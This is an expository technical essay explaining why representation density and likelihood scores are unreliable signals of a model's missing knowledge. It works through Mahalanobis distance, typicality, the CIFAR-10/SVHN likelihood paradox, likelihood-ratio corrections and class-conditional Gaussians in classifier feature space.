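# Why representation density is an unreliable signal of what a model does not know

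## What density measures and what it means not to know

A density score measures how common an input to a machine-learning model is relative to a set of examples, the reference data. Engineers usually compute it from the model's internal representation of the input, a long list of numbers, rather than from the raw text or picture. The score is high when many reference examples have similar representations and low when few do. Researchers often read a low score as a warning that the input is outside what the model has learned.

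The idea behind this reading is that a model should be least reliable where it has seen the least training data. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) described this idea for neural networks in industry. Engineers found it hard to demonstrate that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop identified novel input, which differs significantly from the training data, as an important potential source of errors. Researchers now hope the same idea will help with large language models, which sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent statements that are false or unsupported. If density dropped whenever a model lacked the fact it needed, a developer could detect the gap before the model began its answer. But according to *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova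 and colleagues, 2025), density scores have been very effective for text classification and notably weak for text generation.

In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, like the next toss of a fair coin, and more data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) argues that adding an example to the training set must lower epistemic uncertainty about that example and raise the density of the training data around it. Low density can therefore indicate missing knowledge, but the paper adds that this requires the network to keep different inputs apart. If the network instead maps an unfamiliar input onto the region where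 familiar ones lie, a failure called "feature collapse", density there is high even though the model has never seen anything like that input.

Density measures how many neighbours an input has, but whether those neighbours help with the answer depends on the task. A thousand labelled photographs of cats help a classifier recognise another cat. For a factual question such as where someone was born, a thousand other people's birthplaces are little help, even though the questions look alike and the new one would have many neighbours.

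### Three questions that density tends to merge

It helps to distinguish three questions: whether an input comes from a different source than the reference data, whether the model recognises the subject, and whether its answer will be right. The table below uses short, correctly spelled English quiz questions as the reference data. The answers are hypothetical examples.

| Input | Same source as the reference data? | Subject recognised? | Answer right? |
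|---|---|---|---|
| In which city does the Eiffel Tower stand? | yes | yes | yes: Paris |
| In which city was Barack Obama born? | yes | yes | no: Chicago |
| In which city was Brenda Johnston born? | yes | no | no: Portland |
| What is the first language of Zofia Maj, a baker from a village near Kraków? | yes | no | yes: Polish |
| wot iz teh capitul ov frans | no | yes | yes: Paris |
| A garbled voicemail transcript that asks when Dr Okafor's practice opens | no | no | no: invented hours |

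*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the Obama and Johnston examples. Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, and that association can lead a model to give the wrong birthplace. The model has no such association for Brenda Johnston and produces a plausible city. Both answers are wrong, but only Johnston is unfamiliar to the model, so a score that fell for unfamiliar subjects would miss the Obama error. As the baker example shows, a model can also infer the right answer about someone it has no record of.

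The misspelled question is an out-of-distribution input because its source clearly differs from that of the reference data. A detector that flags it is working as designed, but it discards a correct answer. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, made this objection to runtime monitors, the components that check a neural network's predictions while it operates. They argued that engineers should judge a monitor by the incorrect predictions it discards, and warned that very good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to aircraft that land by camera, uses their term "model scope" for the set of inputs on which a given model is acceptably accurate. Two models trained on the same data can have different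 scopes, even though an input's source is the same for both.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that distance-based scores test whether an input's representation is far from those seen in training. A density score therefore does not quite answer even the question about source. For example, a network trained only to tell cats from dogs has no reason to learn features that set airplanes apart, so its representation of an airplane may be close to its representations of cats.

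A model's claim to recognise a subject is also unreliable. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that two current models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of invented names. Familiarity here means that the model has encountered the subject often enough to recognise it, regardless of what it claims. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) looked for familiarity with athletes in the internal activity of four Polish language models, separately graded the models' answers about the same athletes, and found that familiarity and correctness did not always match.

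*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a strict definition, under which a fact lies outside a model's knowledge only if the model gives the correct answer a probability below some threshold, set higher than one half, for every phrasing of the question. A single phrasing that succeeds places the fact inside the model's knowledge, so one wrong answer is weak evidence of a gap. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found that models often answer wrongly even when they have the required knowledge, across models and datasets. The distinction matters for anyone who wants a model to admit ignorance, because another prompt might help a model that has the fact but not one that lacks it.

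### Hidden states, density and likelihood

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The largest model in Brzezinka's study has 50 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token question produces 500 such vectors. Computing a density score requires choosing which of them to use. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, take the final layer and average over all tokens, which yields one vector for the input and another for the output. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software framework for comparing uncertainty scores, suggests the same kind of average. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead score each token separately and then average the scores. The choice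 matters because an average over a whole question can obscure the two or three tokens of an unfamiliar name.

Density is the amount of probability that a fitted model places near a point, per unit of volume. It is not a probability, and its size depends on the units. If a length is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1 metres, its density is 10 per metre, or 0.1 per centimetre. A single density value therefore means little, but comparing densities at different points is informative when the points are in the same space and the densities come from the same fitted distribution.

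The likelihood of an input is the probability or density that a generative model assigns to it. For a language model it is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn. Say a four-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its likelihood is their product, 1/64. Longer answers nearly always have lower likelihoods, so researchers often use perplexity instead, which corrects for length:

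perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | everything before it) ), summed over the T tokens.

Here the perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model had chosen at each step among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A low perplexity means the model found the text predictable. Perplexity measures the words, while density measures where a hidden state lies relative to those from earlier computations. Neither measures whether the answer is true. After a question about Obama, "Chicago" can be a highly predictable token computed from an ordinary hidden state, whether or not it is the right answer.

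### Mahalanobis distance

The most common density score fits a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to the reference data. The fit needs only the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. For a new hidden state h the score is

MD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, though papers in this field rarely distinguish the two. Under the fitted Gaussian, −log p(h) equals half of MD(h) plus a constant that is the same for every input, so a larger distance means a lower density. With a classifier, researchers usually fit one Gaussian per class and take the smallest distance.

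Suppose two independent features both have mean 0, and their variances are 100 and 1. The squared distance from the centre, scaled by variance, is then x²/100 + y², which is 1 for the point (10, 0) and 9 for the point (0, 3). In Euclidean distance, (10, 0) is more than three times as far from the centre, but it is less surprising because the data often lie 10 from the mean on the first feature and almost never lie 3 from the mean on the second. The log densities at the two points differ by (9 − 1)/2 = 4 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the density at (10, 0) is about e⁴, or 55, times the density at (0, 3).

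The calculation does not depend on what the features mean. If the narrow feature tracked spelling and the wide one tracked whether the model had retrieved a fact, the score would change a lot with a typo and hardly at all with a failed retrieval.

The problem grows with the number of features. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, rewrote the score as a sum over independent directions, in each of which the squared deviation is divided by the variance. For reference examples every direction adds 1 on average, with some scatter. Over 1,000 independent Gaussian directions the scatter of the total comes to about 45, and a surplus of 9 in the one direction that matters disappears in it. Their remedy was the relative Mahalanobis distance:

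RMD(h) = MD(h) − MD₀(h),

where MD₀ is the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to broader background data. In the original version for classifiers the background was the whole training set without its class labels. For their language models, the 2022 paper by Ren and colleagues fitted it to large, general collections of web text. A negative score suggests that an input is closer to the task's reference data than to the background, and a positive score suggests the opposite.

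Suppose the background in the two-feature example has variances of 400 and 1. The points (30, 0) and (0, 3) both have a Mahalanobis distance of 9 to the task data. Their distances to the background are 900/400 = 2.25 and 9, so their relative distances are 6.75 and 0. The relative distance is zero when a deviation is just as rare in the background. It is high when a deviation is unusual for the task but fairly ordinary elsewhere, as one would expect with an input from another subject. Ren and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which familiar and unfamiliar points differed in only one dimension out of many. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The plain distance reached 0.83 and the relative distance 1.0. The simulation was built to have the fault that the method repairs,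 so it explains the mechanism but does not show how often real hidden states have the same fault.

### Why the densest point need not be typical

In many dimensions, the points with the highest density can be ones that almost never occur. Bob Carpenter's case study for Stan, a platform for statistical modelling, shows why with 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Any particular sequence with 80 heads and 20 tails has a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻²², a trillion times less. But there are about 5 × 10²⁰ such sequences and only one with all heads, so a sequence with exactly 80 heads turns up about one time in ten. In a million simulated rounds, Carpenter never saw fewer than 59 heads or more than 96.

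The region where nearly all samples fall is the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) define it formally in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. A sequence of samples is typical if its average −log p lies within a small margin of the distribution's entropy, which is the expected value of −log p. The definition excludes sequences that are too improbable and sequences that are too probable, such as all heads.

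The same thing happens with continuous data. Take a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, which draws each of 1,000 coordinates independently with mean 0 and variance 1. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so it comes to about 1,000. The distance is therefore about √1,000, or 31.6 units, and most samples lie within one unit of that figure. Since log density falls by half the squared distance, the centre is denser than a typical sample by about 500 nats, a factor of roughly 10²¹⁷. Yet no one will ever draw a sample from near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume compared with the shell at 31.6 that its total probability is almost zero despite its higher density. Carpenter makes the same point about people, noting that someone who was average in every respect would be an outlier.

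With Mahalanobis distance, a hidden state exactly at the mean of the reference data scores 0, the most reassuring value possible, while the reference examples average 1,000 if the vectors have 1,000 dimensions. This average holds even for non-Gaussian data because the distance is scaled by the data's own covariance. How tightly the examples' scores cluster around the average depends on the distribution, so real hidden states may form a thicker shell than Gaussian data would. Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured that the gap between density and typicality explains why some image generators assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images, and they proposed a test that flags unusually high likelihood as well as unusually low.

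Text shows a similar pattern. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, note that in machine translation the model's most probable output is often the empty string. When they had people rate stories and summaries, the information content of the best-rated texts clustered around the model's entropy, while the poorly rated ones tended to be too predictable. They add that ordinary language models do not meet the mathematical conditions for a strict typical set, so the idea applies to text only by analogy. Being typical also does not make a text true, since a false birthplace can be exactly as predictable as a true one.

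### From a score to a refusal

An AUROC can be interpreted only if we know which cases count as positive. Flagging the misspelled question about France is correct if the positives are inputs from a different source, but it is a false alarm if they are wrong answers. Studies of density scores have reported AUROCs for both tasks, and a high AUROC on one does not imply a high AUROC on the other.

The usual alternative to a density score is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states with labelled examples, such as answers marked right or wrong. A probe can find the direction that separates the labels and ignore the rest. A plain density score uses no labels, so it takes less work to build but cannot distinguish the directions that matter from those that do not. Information about correctness can still enter a density score through the choice of reference data. Developers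 usually cannot obtain a language model's training data, and Vazhentsev and colleagues observe that the model might perform poorly on parts of it anyway. They fit their Gaussians to tokens from answers that had already passed a quality check.

Abstention means declining to answer, such as by replying "I don't know". A developer can withhold any answer whose score crosses a threshold, or can train the model to abstain by itself. Training requires a signal to decide which training questions the model should refuse. If that signal depended only on the source of the input, the model would learn to refuse the misspelled question about Paris and to keep saying that Obama was born in Chicago.

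## Image generators that find unfamiliar pictures more likely than their own training data

Image generators don't give right or wrong answers, so density is tested here on the simplest task, which is telling whether an input comes from the same source as the reference data. Generators learn the distribution of pictures in far more detail than a single fitted Gaussian can, and many can compute a likelihood for any picture, including one unlike anything in their training data. Training raises the likelihood of the training pictures, and because the total probability is fixed, the likelihood of other pictures should fall. If so, a developer could protect a classifier by rejecting every picture that the generator gives a low likelihood, much as Bishop suggested in 1994.

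*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on modern generators and found that they can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones. Generators trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs.

### The 2018 experiment

The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures of subjects such as dogs, horses and trucks, and the house numbers came from the SVHN dataset. The main model was Glow, an image generator of a type called a normalizing flow. A flow converts the numbers that make up a picture into another list of the same length, called its latent vector, using a function that also runs in reverse. Training shapes the function so that the latent vectors of the training pictures roughly follow a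 standard Gaussian. The likelihood of a picture is the Gaussian density at its latent vector, multiplied by a volume factor that measures how much the function stretches the space around the picture.

Researchers usually report such likelihoods in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the picture. A lower figure means a higher likelihood. Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 on SVHN house numbers. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture, which makes a house number on average about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely as a photograph.

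The same thing happened with a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. New clothing pictures averaged 2.958 bits per dimension and handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset averaged 1.833, which means the model rated the digits as more likely. A model trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN than to faces, and one trained on ImageNet, a large, varied photograph collection, did the same for both SVHN and CIFAR-10. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd pictures could not explain the results. Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST tests and got the same result with two other types of generator: PixelCNN, which predicts a picture one pixel at a time, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each picture into a short code and reconstructs it.

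The failure did not occur when the datasets were swapped. A Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, as Bishop's proposal requires.

Several obvious explanations turned out to be wrong. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. The volume factor does not fully explain the gap either. It put SVHN ahead in the original model, where the Gaussian part of the likelihood was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be. But when the team trained a version of Glow whose volume factor is the same for every picture, SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

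This constant-volume version was simple enough to analyse. The researchers approximated the log density around the average picture by a quadratic function. If the new data and the training data have the same average, the linear terms cancel, which leaves

average log density of new data − average log density of training data ≈ ½ · curvature · (variance of new data − variance of training data),

summed over all the pixels and colours. The log density curves downwards, so the curvature is negative and the data with the smaller variance get the higher likelihood. For the three colour channels, the variances summed over pixels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 in CIFAR-10. SVHN varies less in every channel, so the formula puts it ahead whatever weights the model has learned. In the paper's words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

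A quadratic is a crude approximation to a deep network's density, and the full calculation covers only the constant-volume model. But the analysis correctly predicted that moving a picture's pixel values towards mid-grey would raise its likelihood. It also fits the finding that pictures of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

### Why even a perfect model can fail

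It would be natural to blame the generators for learning their training data badly. But Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, showed that a perfect model can fail in the same way. Suppose the model P has density p, and the new data come from a distribution Q with density q. For any input x,

−log p(x) = −log q(x) + log( q(x) / p(x) ).

Averaging both sides over the new data turns the first term on the right into the entropy of Q and the second into the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P:

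E_Q[ −log p(x) ] = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P).

The divergence is zero if the new data follow the model exactly and positive otherwise, so a detector needs this term. The entropy measures how varied the new data are and does not depend on the model. For a perfect model's own data, only the entropy H(P) remains. New data therefore have a higher average log density than the model's own data whenever H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P) is less than H(P).

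A model N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, can match its training data perfectly and still give a higher average log density to new data from N(0, 0.01). The average log density under the model is −½ log 2π minus half the average of x², which is about −0.92 for the new data and −1.42 for the training data. In the formula, the new data have an entropy of −0.884 (the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative) and a divergence of 1.808, which add up to 0.924. The divergence reflects the mismatch, but the new data's entropy is below the training data's by more than the divergence adds.

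The difference of 0.495 nats per dimension adds up to about 1,500 nats over 3,072 independent dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. The log densities of the model's own samples typically vary by only about 39 nats around their average, so nearly every new sample would score above nearly every familiar one. A detector that flagged low-density samples as unfamiliar would have an AUROC close to 0, far worse than guessing.

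The 2018 measurements allow a rough comparison of the two terms, entropy and divergence, in real pictures. A Glow model trained on SVHN gave new pictures of house numbers from that dataset 2.057 bits per dimension. A divergence cannot be negative, so the entropy of SVHN is at most 2.057 bits per dimension, apart from sampling error. The CIFAR-10 model gave the same pictures 2.389 bits, so their divergence from it was at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per picture. The house numbers were therefore a poor match for the model. But if 2.057 is close to their true entropy, the divergence would have had to exceed 1.4 bits per dimension for the model to give them a lower density than CIFAR-10 pictures.

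Entropy may not be the whole explanation. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would presumably give house numbers almost no probability. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that the divergence from a perfect model is infinite if the two kinds of picture do not overlap at all, and that the finite values seen in practice suggest poor fit is part of the cause. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt that real datasets are completely separate, because the slightest Gaussian noise in either would make them overlap. That is true, but such a slight overlap could still leave the divergence enormous.

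Some experimental evidence also suggests that fit matters. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) replaced the single Gaussian for latent vectors with a mixture of well-separated Gaussians and assigned each training picture to one of them, by its label or by automatic clustering. In one test, they trained Glow on the trousers and sneakers in FashionMNIST. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,372 with one Gaussian to 2,680 with two. The entropy of the digits was unchanged, so the whole increase came from the divergence. However, they used only small subsets of the data, because a full dataset would need many clusters.

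### Testing for typicality

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a typicality test that averages the negative log-likelihoods of a batch of M inputs and measures how far this average is, in either direction, from the average over the training set. They set the threshold by drawing many batches of M held-out pictures of the familiar kind and choosing the deviation that 99% of these batches stayed below.

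With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two pictures and all SVHN batches of ten. It wrongly flagged about 1% of familiar batches. With Glow trained on SVHN instead, it flagged 98% of CIFAR-10 batches of two.

Larger batches help because averaging reduces random scatter. The average of ten log-likelihoods varies less than a third as much as a single one, while the difference between the two datasets' means stays the same. But the calculation assumes that every input in the batch comes from the same source, so a system that must judge inputs one at a time, as a chatbot does with its users' questions, cannot gain accuracy this way.

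If unfamiliar data has the same average likelihood as the training data, the test cannot detect it with a batch of any size. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR pictures had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new faces did, so the test could not have rejected the CIFAR pictures without also rejecting faces. By the entropy formula, a dataset passes the test whenever H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P) is close to H(P), so a low entropy H(Q) can exactly offset a large divergence. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the test accounts for the entropy of the reference data but not that of the incoming data.

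The test's results also depended heavily on the generator. Nalisnick and colleagues included pictures of letters among the unfamiliar sets for models trained on clothing. The test flagged 99% of batches of two letters with a VAE, but only about 1% of batches of 25 with PixelCNN, whose likelihoods for letters and clothing overlapped almost completely.

More basically, Li and colleagues object that what counts as "typical" depends on the property one measures. Consider a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions and the point whose coordinates are all 1. Its distance from the centre is √1,000, exactly where the samples concentrate, so a test based on density would classify it as typical. But its coordinates average 1, while those of real samples average close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A test based on that average would reject this point and accept the centre. Someone has to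 decide which properties matter, and that depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like.

### Subtracting a second likelihood

If entropy is the problem, an estimate of each picture's complexity should help to correct for it. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) measured complexity by the picture's size after lossless compression. For generators trained on CIFAR-10, compressed size and likelihood correlated at −0.90 or stronger across the paper's datasets. File size alone was about as misleading as the generator's likelihood. When used to detect pictures of house numbers, PNG file size had an AUROC of 0.077, and Glow's negative log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.083.

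They confirmed the link in a controlled experiment with pictures of random noise. Averaging the noise over larger and larger blocks made the pictures simpler without giving them any recognisable content, and their likelihood rose as the blocks grew. To correct for this, they subtracted the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

with both terms in bits per dimension. A high score means that the generator needs many bits for a picture that a general-purpose compressor can store in few. The table gives AUROCs from Serrà and colleagues for single pictures, using Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a compressor called FLIF. The middle column is a one-picture version of the typicality test, which scores each picture by how far its log-likelihood is from the average.

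| Unfamiliar pictures | Low likelihood | Distance from average log-likelihood | Corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform colour | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.001 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| Other everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
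| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Likelihood alone detects noise perfectly, since noise is more complex than any photograph. It fails worst on the simplest pictures, and the correction fixes nearly all of those failures. The correction is weakest on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC was 0.736 with Glow and only 0.535 with PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN. Some of the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-100 also appear in CIFAR-10, so a perfect score would not make sense, but these two datasets also differ mainly in what the pictures show.

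The corrected score also depends on the compressor. With Glow trained on clothing, it separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.997 using FLIF, but only 0.493, no better than guessing, using JPEG2000. The paper reports that larger generators do better, with the AUROC for house numbers rising from 0.783 to 0.950 when the number of steps in the flow doubled. It lists both figures as PNG results, but elsewhere it gives the larger model 0.787 with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF, so the gain may come from the compressor rather than the size of the model.

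*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) developed a similar correction for a practical problem in biology. A classifier that identifies bacteria from their DNA will often be given species missing from its training data, and it may confidently assign them to a known class. The team trained a generator on DNA from known classes, but the likelihoods it assigned barely separated those classes from new ones (AUROC 0.626). The likelihood depended heavily on a sequence's GC-content, the share of its letters that are G or C. Unrelated bacteria can have similar GC-content, so a new species could receive a high likelihood without containing any of the patterns that identify the known ones.

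Their remedy was to train a second generator, with the same architecture, on corrupted copies of the training sequences. Replacing a random 10–20% of the letters destroys most of the specific patterns and leaves general statistics such as GC-content for the second model to learn. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the second model. If both models handle the general statistics equally well, that part cancels and only the specific patterns affect the score. The method also works on pictures. In the comparison by Serrà and colleagues, its AUROC is 0.997 for digits against clothing and 0.912 for house numbers against CIFAR-10 photographs.

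However, the developer has to choose the amount of corruption. Ren and colleagues tuned it on a separate set of unfamiliar inputs, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 pictures for the house-number test. They note that simulated examples can be used when no real ones are available, but either way the developer is guessing what unfamiliar inputs look like.

The complexity correction is a likelihood ratio too. A compressor that stores x in L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), so subtracting the compressed size amounts to dividing by the likelihood under a very general model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show why such ratios help. For a second model R with density r,

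E_Q[ log p(x) − log r(x) ] = KL(Q ‖ R) − KL(Q ‖ P).

The entropy of the new data appears in both likelihoods and cancels. The relative Mahalanobis distance has the same form but compares two Gaussians fitted to hidden states.

But cancelling the entropy does not guarantee the correct ranking. If the second model in the earlier example is N(0, 4), the log ratio is log 2 − 0.375x², which averages 0.69 for the new data and 0.32 for the model's own, so the new data still look more familiar. With N(0, 0.25) as the second model, the averages are −0.68 and 0.81, and the ranking is correct. The broad Gaussian gives the wrong ranking because it fits the model's own data much better than it fits the narrow new data. The method therefore needs a second model that fits the unfamiliar inputs well enough, and choosing one again requires some idea of what those inputs will be.

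### Why density depends on the coordinates

A change of units divides every density by the same number and leaves the ranking as it was. But a change of coordinates that stretches some regions more than others can alter the ranking without losing any information. In one dimension, if z = f(x) for an invertible function f, then

density at z = (density at x) / |f′(x)|.

Le Lan and Dinh use the cumulative distribution function F, which gives the probability of a value no greater than x, as the change of coordinates. The slope of F at x is the density at x, so the change-of-variables formula divides the density by itself, and the result is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. For a standard Gaussian, the density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = 3, which is 90 times lower. In the new coordinates, these points become 0.5 and 0.9987, and both have density 1. A typicality test cannot distinguish them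 either, because every point now has exactly the average log density.

Other functions reverse the order. If the slope of f is the square of the original density, the new density is one divided by the old. The density is then 2.5 at the centre and 226 at x = 3. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable change of coordinates can give the points almost any density ranking, in any number of dimensions. In two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Requiring the latent vectors to follow a standard Gaussian therefore does not guarantee that outliers have low density.

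These functions are deliberately awkward, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design representations to mislead a detector. But every representation of a picture already reflects choices made without outliers in mind, such as how the camera responds to light and how software shrinks the image. As a less contrived example, they generated an image in which nearly all pixels were shades of black and about one in a thousand was white. A person would pick out the white pixels as unusual, but the black pixels were spread over a thousand times as much colour space, so the two had about the same density. Density singled out only pixels of a slightly lighter dark grey, which a viewer would hardly notice.

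The ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. But computing the ratio requires a second distribution, which the training data alone do not supply.

### Newer generators and the need for two densities

Generators that fit their training data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Li and colleagues (2025) trained normalizing flows of several sizes on CelebA faces and used their likelihoods to detect CIFAR-10 pictures. The flows that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point a better fit went with a lower AUROC. They reported a similar conflict between fit and detection for Gaussians fitted to a classifier's features.

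The researchers also tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures and produce much better images than Glow did. The researchers scored each picture by the model's error in removing noise, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. This score was reasonably good at detecting unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist dataset, but it failed badly on close-up pictures of textures. When the researchers added noise to the texture pictures, the model often restored them accurately even though it had never trained on that dataset. A model that has learned how edges and surfaces generally look can apply this to new kinds of pictures, which helps it generate images but makes unfamiliar ones harder to detect.

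Li and colleagues argue that the trouble starts with the question. A density model estimates how probable a picture is if it comes from the familiar source. A detector needs the probability that the picture came from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule,

odds that x is from outside = prior odds × p_out(x) / p_in(x).

The density p_in is only the denominator of the ratio and in general does not determine it. In one example, a dataset contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captures the frequency of each breed makes a typical dog 100 times less likely than a typical cat. Both animals are familiar, and the difference does not help detect pictures of other species.

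The paper illustrates the conflict with familiar data from N(0, 1) and outside data from N(2, 1). The true density of the familiar data falls with distance from 0, so a detector that uses it ranks points by |x|. Its AUROC is the probability that an outside point Y is farther from 0 than a familiar point X. This happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. Both are Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent, so each is positive with probability Φ(√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The AUROC is therefore

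0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855.

Suppose the true density is replaced with a badly wrong one, a Gaussian of variance 1 whose mean is far to the left of all the data. Its density falls steadily from left to right across both datasets, so it ranks points by x. Its AUROC is the probability that Y is greater than X, which is 0.921. No detector can achieve a higher AUROC on this pair, because the true density ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) equals exp(2x − 2), which also increases with x.

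The wrong model outperforms the true density only because its error happens to be in the direction that helps detect this outside data. If the outside data came from N(−2, 1) instead, the wrong model's AUROC would drop to 0.079, while the true density would still score 0.855. Density is a reasonable choice for a developer who has no idea what unfamiliar inputs will look like, but a developer who has some idea can do better by building it into the score.

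## Distance in the feature space of image classifiers

A density ranking depends on how pictures are described, and a trained classifier provides an alternative to pixels. It computes a hidden state at every layer, which image researchers usually call features. Two photographs of horses can differ in nearly every pixel and still have similar features, because the classifier has learned to give them the same label. Density in feature space should therefore depend more on what a picture shows and less on how smooth its background is.

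### One Gaussian per class

Lee et al. (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted a very simple density model to the features of a trained classifier. They recorded the training pictures' features from the layer just before the output, then computed the mean vector μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ for the spread around the means. They scored a new picture by the Mahalanobis distance from its features h to the nearest class mean.

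The shared covariance has a justification. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, and all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

log P(class c | h) = μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ h − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c + a term that is the same for every class.

This is linear in h, like the softmax layer that turns features into class probabilities in an ordinary classifier. The classifier's features might therefore be roughly Gaussian, although the algebra does not prove it. To check, the team assigned each test picture to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance, which was as accurate as using the softmax layer.

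The table gives their results for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures. The middle column is the share of house numbers that a threshold rejects when it is set to accept 95% of the photographs. ODIN, the best earlier method, adjusts the softmax probabilities and slightly alters the picture.

| Score | House numbers caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
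| Highest class probability | 32% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 87% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55% | 0.939 |
| with altered input | 92% | 0.983 |
| with several layers combined | 91% | 0.984 |
| with both | 96% | 0.991 |

On the same two datasets, Glow's likelihoods were far worse than guessing, so using distance in feature space replaced a badly misleading score with a useful one. But the plain distance did worse than ODIN, and the best results needed both additions. The first changes every pixel slightly to bring the picture closer to its nearest class, which tends to reduce the distance more for familiar pictures. The second adds up distances from several layers, using learned weights.

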